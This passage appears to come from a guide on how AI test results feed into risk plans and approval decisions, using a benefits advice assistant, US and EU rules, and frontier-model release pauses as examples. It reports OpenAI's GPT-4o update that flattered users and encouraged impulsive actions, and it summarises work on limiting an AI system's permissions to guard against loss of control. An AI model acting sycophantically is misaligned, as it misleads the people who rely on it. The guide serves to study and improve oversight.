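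The figure of 6 in 850 also assumes that every self-employment question reaches staff. The router that sorts the questions is a new component with errors of its own. Suppose it misses 15 of the 150, perhaps because the claimants write that they "drive for an app" and never mention self-employment. The assistant would answer those 15 as well, and at its 16% error rate it would get 2.4 of them wrong:

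(6 + 15 × 0.16) / (850 + 15) = 8.4 / 865, or about 1.0%.

If m is the share of self-employment questions that the router misses, the expected rate is (6 + 24m) / (850 + 150m). It reaches the 2% limit only when the router misses just over half of them. However, the formula assumes that the missed questions are no harder than the rest, and a vague description could easily confuse both the router and the search. If 12 of the 15 missed questions led to harmful answers, the rate would be 2.1%. Testers should therefore count the missed questions and mark the answers to them.

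The fresh test also has to be large enough. If the true rate is 1.0%, a test with 865 answers has only about a two-in-three chance of producing an interval wholly below 2%. With about 1,300 answers, that chance rises above 80%. Since staff will handle some of the questions, the agency writes 1,500 new ones.

Suppose the router sends 203 of these to staff and leaves 1,297 for the assistant, which gives 14 harmful answers. That is 1.1%, with an interval of 0.6% to 1.8%, so the restricted assistant passes.

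### Restating the residual risk

The agency might now record a residual risk of 1.1%, but this figure excludes the people whose questions went to staff. Staff also make mistakes, and they now handle the hard questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot that helps caseworkers with public benefit rules. The chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. If that is a relative gain in overall accuracy, the caseworkers answered at most about 71% of the questions correctly without help, since 71% × 1.4 is about 100%. Everyday questions may be easier, but the result is a good reason not to assume that staff answer every question correctly.

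Specialists should therefore mark the 203 staff answers too. If 12 of them are harmful, the whole service gives 26 harmful answers to 1,500 questions, or 1.7%, with an interval of 1.2% to 2.5%. The assistant has met its criterion, but the test would not then show that the whole service meets the same limit. The approver needs to see both results, because a harmful answer affects a claimant in the same way whether it comes from software or a person.

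| | Plan before testing | Plan after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, especially on self-employment |
| Likelihood | Guess of 1% | 1.1% of the assistant's answers and 5.9% of staff answers |
| Severity | Delayed claims | Overpayments that claimants must repay |
| Measure | Instruction to use only official guidance | The same instruction, and a router that sends self-employment questions to staff |
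| Owner | Product manager | Product manager for the router, claims manager for staff answers |
| Evidence | None yet | Fresh test of 1,500 questions on a fixed version |
| Residual risk | "Low" | About 37 harmful answers a week from the assistant and 32 from staff |

The last row is much more informative than "low", and it gives the agency something to check after launch. For example, if the share of questions about self-employment doubled near a tax deadline, the assistant's expected error rate would rise from 1.0% to about 1.3% and the router would send staff twice as many questions. The plan should include a level at which the agency will review the measure.

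### When a measure creates a new risk

The most obvious new risk in this case is longer waits for answers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) treats access to SNAP, the American food benefits programme, as a queueing problem. In the simplest queueing model, the average time between a question's arrival and its answer is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). Suppose each of the agency's five local teams can answer 20 questions an hour and already receives 16. The average time is a quarter of an hour. If the router adds three questions an hour to a team's load, an increase of less than a fifth, the average time quadruples to an hour. Some claimants will give up or miss a deadline, and that harm belongs in the plan too.

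Filters can also block good answers. Suppose the agency adds a second AI model that checks every answer and stops 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the good ones. In the original test of 1,000 questions, it would have stopped 24 harmful answers and about 49 good ones. This might be acceptable if claimants can ask a member of staff instead, but not if they get no answer.

The way a checker receives its information can make such mistakes more common. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI models that were checking compliance work. A detailed account of the procedure behind the work led some of the models to confidently reject correct work, although the worry had been that it would make them miss errors. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this, so the agency should measure wrongly blocked and wrongly passed answers separately.

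A cheaper measure is a notice telling claimants to check what the assistant has told them, but it may be least effective for the claimants who most need to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that participants who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong. A notice is worth adding, but the agency should not lower its estimate of the residual risk because of it unless a test with claimants shows that they do check.

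### How well people catch errors

Many mitigation plans rely on a person to catch the system's errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats this review as a control that itself needs testing. A heavy workload, incomplete information or an approval step at the wrong point can weaken it. Automation bias can also weaken it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an agency cannot safely assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as reviewers in another organisation.

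*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows that review can help on average and still fail when it is most needed. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw answers from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the cited sources supported those answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

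The 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right matter most for a mitigation plan.

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Kept the right answer | Abandoned it | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source supported CORA's answer | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| At least one source supported it | 8 | 15 | 35% |

The groups are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Its cause is less certain, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. Either way, the physicians provided little protection against wrong answers that seemed well supported.

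The benefits assistant would often put its reviewers in this position. Seventeen of its 24 harmful answers on self-employment cited a genuine official page about the wrong group of people. Across all 48 cases, the physicians kept the right answer 65% of the time. Reviewers who did equally well would catch 15 or 16 of the 24 harmful drafts, fewer than the 19 the agency needs. The agency's reviewers might do worse, because they start from a finished draft, while the physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which answering first reduced over-reliance.

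Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of these, they had adopted the AI's error. But this percentage counts all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. On the same basis, the physicians who used CORA abandoned a right answer in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3.1%. The pathologists still did better, though a low figure may be due more to an accurate model than to careful reviewers. An agency that wants to know how many errors its staff will catch should count only the cases in which the draft is wrong.

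Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. For the benefits assistant, this suggests showing staff the exact sentence of guidance next to the claimant's circumstances, instead of a long explanation of the model's reasoning. Staff could also note which rules apply before they open the draft.

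*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest form of human control but also the slowest, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. It recommends keeping such approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people. If a proper check takes three minutes, reviewing all 4,000 answers a week would take 200 hours. Three full-time reviewers would have less than two minutes for each answer. Reviewing only the 600 or so answers on self-employment would take 30 hours, which one person could manage.

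Whichever drafts it chooses, the agency can test its reviewers with planted errors, as the tenants' advice service could. The test should include drafts that cite a real but irrelevant page. The plan should then use the share of planted errors that the reviewers caught.

### Working backwards from wrong answers

Removing an AI system's ability to take a dangerous action is usually safer than asking a person to watch for it. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (May 2026), Pistillo, Faraone and Herman proposed a way to choose such restrictions. An organisation first tests the system on a benchmark that resembles its own work. It then lists what the system would need to act on its wrong answers, including affordances, such as network access, and permissions, such as being allowed to edit a file. Finally, the organisation removes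 whatever the wrong actions need but the right action does not.

Pistillo and colleagues use the example of an assistant that handles classified documents. An analyst cleared to see secret material asks it to summarise notes from a top secret briefing, and some lines of the notes have no classification marking. In the right answer, the assistant proposes markings for a person to confirm and leaves the unmarked lines out of its summary. In one wrong answer, it labels all those lines unclassified and summarises them, which could reveal top secret information. The paper lists ten permissions that the wrong answers might require, four of which show how the method works.

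| Permission | Does the right answer need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Propose markings | Yes | Keep |
| Summarise marked lines that the analyst may see | Yes | Keep |
| Write proposed markings into the notes | No | Remove |
| Summarise unmarked lines | No | Remove |

Without the last two permissions, the assistant cannot carry out any of the three wrong answers but can still do its job properly. This applies least privilege, an old security principle that a program should get only the access it needs.

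The idea is sensible, but so far it rests on one illustrative question. Pistillo and colleagues assume the restrictions can be enforced, and acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic or leave out important situations. A multiple-choice question also includes only the mistakes its writer thought of. Pistillo and colleagues would act only on statistically significant errors, which seems too strict when the harm is severe, because one dangerous answer is reason enough to remove a permission the system never needs.

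The method would not have helped much with the 24 harmful answers on self-employment, because the assistant needs the same permission to write a wrong answer as a right one. The method would be more useful if the agency later let the assistant update claims. If the assistant then closed a claim by mistake during a test, the agency could remove its power to close claims and still let it give advice.

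### How the rules connect testing to the plan

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to arrange tests and write risk mitigation plans before they deploy "high-impact" AI. Both must be based on what is likely to happen in real use, and agencies must also state the benefits they expect. AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Except where they had granted a waiver, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the memorandum's minimum practices, which include independent review and signed acceptance of the risk.

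The memorandum limits what an agency can decide after a failed test, though it does not set out the steps for getting from that test to a new plan. If a high-impact system does not perform well enough, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies. If proper mitigation is impossible, the agency must stop using the system. OMB also requires agencies to set procedures for reassessing a system after a "significant modification", which includes an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Adding the router to the benefits assistant would probably qualify, because the original 3% result would no longer describe the service claimants use.

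NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework links testing to risk management through two of its four functions. In the *AI RMF Core* (2023), Measure covers testing and documenting the results, and Manage covers how an organisation responds to them. Under Measure, the organisation shows how the system performs in conditions similar to actual use, and that the residual risk is within its tolerance. It also regularly assesses whether its existing controls work, which would include the router and the reviewers. Under Manage, it decides whether to proceed, ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and then mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts them. It also considers alternatives that do not use AI. NIST is revising the framework.

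The framework defines residual risk in *Framing Risk* as the risk that remains after treatment, but in the Manage function as the sum of all unmitigated risks. An agency using the second definition might mark self-employment as "mitigated" once it had installed the router, and leave out the questions that the router misses. The first definition is safer because it keeps those errors in the plan.

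The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in making testing part of risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires high-risk systems to be tested to identify the most appropriate risk management measures, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could repair the benefits assistant's search would therefore find it hard to justify relying on a warning notice.

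Article 9 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI connected with the product laws in Annex I. High-risk systems on the market or in service before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For existing systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

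Article 9 requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall residual risk. A single limit on the average error rate, like the benefits agency's 2%, cannot ensure this. If 8% of the test questions had been about self-employment instead of 15%, the same assistant would have had an expected error rate of about 1.9%. It could have met the agency's limit without any change to the plan, while still giving a harmful answer to about one in six questions from self-employed people.

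## The sign-off decision

Under its revised plan, the benefits agency expects about 69 harmful answers a week, 37 from the assistant and 32 from staff. Somebody now has to decide whether faster answers justify that much harm to claimants. Testers can report the figures, but they have no authority to make that decision.

The decision depends heavily on how often the present service gives harmful answers. Suppose specialists marked 1,500 of its answers and found 45 harmful ones, or 3%. At 4,000 questions a week, that is 120 harmful answers, so the new service would prevent about 51 a week. Delaying it for eight weeks to collect more evidence would then expose claimants to about 400 extra harmful answers. If the present service's rate were only 1%, the new service would instead add about 29 a week. An approver who sees only the new system's results may assume that refusal is the safe choice,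 but that is true only in the second case.

### The approver and the documents

In the United States, OMB tells federal agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept AI risks at the lowest appropriate level. It encourages agencies to choose officials who are responsible for what the AI is meant to achieve. For the benefits assistant, that might be the head of the claims service, who knows what a wrong answer does to a claimant but also wants shorter queues. An official from another department would have less to gain from approval but know less about claims. A board, like Waymo's, brings more expertise, though each member may assume that another has read the failed tests. For a service of this size, one sensible arrangement is to leave the decision with the head of claims and let an independent reviewer take objections to someone more senior.

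The approver needs the test report, the revised risk mitigation plan, the impact assessment and any reviewer's comments. Reading some of the failures also helps. The assistant gave 14 harmful answers in its final test, and reading them all would take perhaps half an hour. The approver would then know whether "harmful" usually means a small underpayment or a debt of thousands of pounds.

The record of the decision should state the exact version, the permitted use, the residual risk, the reasons for accepting it, any conditions and an end date. Without the version and the use, nobody can tell later whether the approval still applies.

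### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is suitable | Example for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets its criteria and the residual risk is acceptable | Open it to all claimants |
| Approve with conditions | The risk is acceptable only within certain limits | Open it to a quarter of claimants for three months |
| Send back | A repair or a missing piece of evidence could change the decision | Find out why staff answer 5.9% of self-employment questions harmfully |
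| Reject | No practical measure makes the risk acceptable, or the present service is better | Keep the present service |

A condition is useful only if somebody can check whether the agency is meeting it. "Staff will monitor the assistant closely" is too vague to check. A better condition is that specialists mark 200 of the assistant's answers every week, and the claims manager switches the assistant off if seven or more are harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers stays at 1.1%, the chance of a false alarm in any given week is less than 1%. If the rate rises to 4%, the check has about a 70% chance of detecting the change in the first week and about 90% within two weeks.

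Conditional approvals also need an end date. Otherwise a three-month trial can continue for years because nobody has a reason to stop it. With an end date, the people who want to keep the system have to come back with evidence.

When approvers send a system back, they should name the question the team has to answer. If they ask only for "more testing", the team may run many more easy test items without resolving the original doubt.

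### Federal rules for high-impact AI

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires a US agency to complete an impact assessment before it deploys high-impact AI, in addition to the testing and risk plan. The assessment must cover the AI's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who took no part in development then looks for gaps. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and show them to the person who accepts the risk, who has to sign.

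An official who signs cannot easily deny knowing about a problem the reviewer raised. However, OMB does not require the agency to resolve the reviewer's concerns, so the official can read a serious objection and sign anyway. An agency could fix this by requiring a written answer to each objection. The signature does not replace the separate security authorisation that federal information systems need.

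Many agencies buy AI from companies that will not share their code or models. OMB lets these agencies test a product by sending it queries, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. Sending queries is better where practical, because otherwise the vendor runs a test that its own sale depends on.

There are three ways for an agency to deploy AI without following all the minimum practices.

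| Route | Who decides | Grounds | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The agency's chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Yearly renewal, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer | The trial is limited in scale and duration | People can opt in or out where possible, and the practices apply where practicable |
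| Finding that a listed use is not high-impact | An appropriate official, in writing to the chief AI officer | The AI's output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | The chief AI officer can overrule the finding, and the agency publishes a summary |

The pilot exemption is reasonable because some evidence comes only from real use, but OMB puts no number on "limited". A pilot with 5,000 claimants could do as much harm as the full launch of a smaller service.

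The third route matters most for a system like the benefits assistant. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits. The assistant could affect that ability even if it only explains the rules and staff decide every claim, because claimants may never apply if it wrongly tells them they are ineligible.

### The record at the April 2026 deadline

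Agencies had a year to put the practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes agencies' compliance shortly after the deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop had contacted 28 agencies by then.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four uses or returned them to pre-deployment |
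| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied |
| NASA | Reported guardrails for its one high-impact use, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
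| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had not published an updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs seems to have done the most work. Its 90 uses include software that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and the four withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect. Still, a completed inventory field shows only that the department has described its testing, and outsiders would need the test results to judge its quality.

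The reclassifications are harder to judge. The two Energy uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency's was a records management system. General office software may well fall outside OMB's definition, since it is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a use removes the testing, review and sign-off requirements together, so it deserves as much scrutiny as a waiver.

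FedScoop found very few waivers. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document search tool from independent review, although the Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact. If that classification was right, the tool did not need a waiver.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An approver can have plenty of evidence and still make the wrong decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

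The company gave a fuller account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, it had the following evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | The measurements did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
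| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | They worried about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy |
| Evaluation of sycophancy for deployment | None | OpenAI had research on related problems but had not made it part of the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that agreed too readily with ordinary users could pass them all.

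OpenAI had to weigh the favourable numbers against the testers' vague unease. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

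The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating that the update had added to training. The update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that learns to agree with them will do well in both training and testing.

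OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update on the testers' subjective impressions alone. It could also have delayed the update for a few days to test those impressions. For example, testers could write 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, and count how often each version endorses it. If the old version endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 25%, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 8 to 22 percentage points. A measured increase of that size would have been much harder to dismiss than the testers' impressions.

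OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them perfectly and A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These changes address the failure directly, but senior staff still decide how much weight to give a tester's doubts. A firmer rule would let any two expert testers pause a release until somebody has investigated their concern.

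### Frontier releases in late 2026

Under US federal policy, the companies that build frontier models still decide when to release them. An executive order in June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for identifying "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Under a voluntary programme, developers can give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

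Developers can also approve a model on the condition that only certain users have access. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations. This restriction makes misuse less likely, but with so many organisations involved, the company has to rely on each partner to control its own staff.

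In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development. In effect, Anthropic has sent its own systems back for more work on both.

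Anthropic has separately delayed the training of its next model from November to January. Current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and the company may extend the delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not react badly to the delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend.

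Approval for public release comes too late for some risks, because a company can use a new model in its own research long before customers see it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A waiting period reduces risk only if evaluators use the time to test the model and the company is prepared to act on what they find.

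Amodei wants the law to take part of the decision away from companies like Anthropic. In June, he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals include tests by government agencies or organisations they license. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

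For now, the main federal arrangement is the White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for the first steps. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists them.

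| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and prevent unexpected access to digital or technical systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

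*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". That criticism seems fair so far, because a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not examined anything yet, and none of the four steps lets the auditor stop a release. The auditors could still make a difference if boards receive their reports before each release and must explain any decision to release against their advice.

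### Internal and outside reviewers

Internal reviewers can usually see more of a system than outside reviewers can, but usually have more reason to keep quiet about what they find. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, noting that internal audits can suffer from conflicts of interest and that outside auditors may lack critical information.

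Either problem can make a favourable review worth less. Suppose 20% of systems that reach review have a serious fault, and reviewers never raise a false alarm. An internal reviewer with full access would find 80% of the faults but report only half of them, for fear of upsetting colleagues. An outside reviewer would report everything but, with poor access, find only 40% of the faults. Both reviewers would therefore report 40% of the faults, and a clean report from either would lower the chance of a serious fault from 20% to

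(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80) = 13%.

An outside reviewer with full access, who found and reported 80% of the faults, would lower it to about 5%.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access like that of employees. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun to work with some. The arrangement deals with the access problem, but evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may start to think like them. Fixed terms and a right to publish would help protect their independence.

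Another difficulty is that under the accord each company hires and pays its own auditor, who will probably want the contract renewed. The auditor's incentives would be better if someone else appointed them, or if the company had to give public reasons for dismissing them. The government licensing that Amodei proposes would let a regulator remove auditors who approve everything, though companies might still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

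The term "third party" also needs checking. Kim and colleagues define it as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition could include someone from another office of the same organisation, much like the reviewer OMB requires. Such a person is independent of the project but not of the organisation's leaders.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish an audit from assurance. In their usage, an audit is mainly a check of a system's results after deployment for failures to comply. Assurance also covers the system's development, continues throughout its life and includes recommendations for improvement. Their method consists of a chart of responsibilities, interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried it on a document tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency,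 and interviewed six experts. The results are encouraging but early. The researchers applied the method themselves, so the trial does not show whether other assessors would find the same problems.

Outside review is worth its cost more often for large systems than for small ones. Suppose a hidden fault in the benefits assistant would double its harmful answers, adding 37 a week, and each costs the agency and the claimant £300 to correct. If nobody noticed for ten weeks, the fault would cost about £111,000. A £40,000 outside review is worth buying if it has more than a 36% chance of finding such a fault in time, while an £8,000 internal review needs only about a 7% chance. For a service with ten times as many users, an outside review at the same price would need less than a 4% chance. The agency might therefore use an internal reviewer for most changes and pay an outsider for the first launch.

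*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* takes a similar position. The British framework suggests that high-risk AI may need an external audit before deployment, while lower-risk tools can have lighter checks. Outside reviewers should also start early. A reviewer who starts a week before launch may find a fault after the organisation has announced the date, when it has a strong reason to call the fault minor.

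### Changes that end an approval

An approval should lapse when a change makes the evidence behind it misleading. OMB's definition of a "significant modification" is similar and covers changes to the AI itself and to the context, scope or purpose of its use.

| Change to the benefits assistant or its use | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| Staff correct a spelling mistake in the guidance | None |
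| The supplier replaces the model | It lapses until the new version passes formal tests |
| Staff start to use the assistant's answers to decide claims | It lapses, and the agency needs a new impact assessment |
| The government changes the rules for one benefit | It lapses for that benefit until the agency has updated the guidance and tested the answers |
| The agency moves the staff who handle self-employment questions to other work | It lapses, because a measure in the risk plan has gone |
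| Testers find serious errors in the original answer key | The approver reviews the decision, even though the system is the same |

A new use is the easiest of these changes to miss, because no engineer has to modify the system. If staff start copying the assistant's answers into decision letters, an error that once misled a claimant could become an official refusal. The 1.1% error rate might stay the same, but the approver accepted it when the expected harm was less serious.

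A supplier's model update should void the approval even if the supplier says the new model is better. The agency can ask for a contract that fixes the model version, but suppliers eventually retire old models. If testing takes six weeks and the supplier gives four weeks' notice, the agency will spend two weeks either without the assistant or with an untested version. It should therefore negotiate a notice period longer than its tests take.

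The agency can look for unannounced updates by asking the assistant the same 500 questions every night. If about 12 answers usually differ in substance from the night before, and one night 80 do, something has probably changed.

Small changes can also add up. OpenAI found that each change in its GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The agency should therefore limit how many small changes it can make between full formal tests.

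Emergencies need a separate rule because fixing a harmful fault cannot wait for a full round of tests. When OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on the Sunday night, it made another change to a system that hundreds of millions of people were using. The benefits agency could let its duty manager switch the assistant off, block a topic or restore the last approved version without asking anyone. It could approve any other emergency repair for, say, 72 hours, after which the assistant would return to the approved version unless the approver had seen new test results. The approved version needs a quick check before the agency restores it, because the benefit rules may have changed since it was last used.
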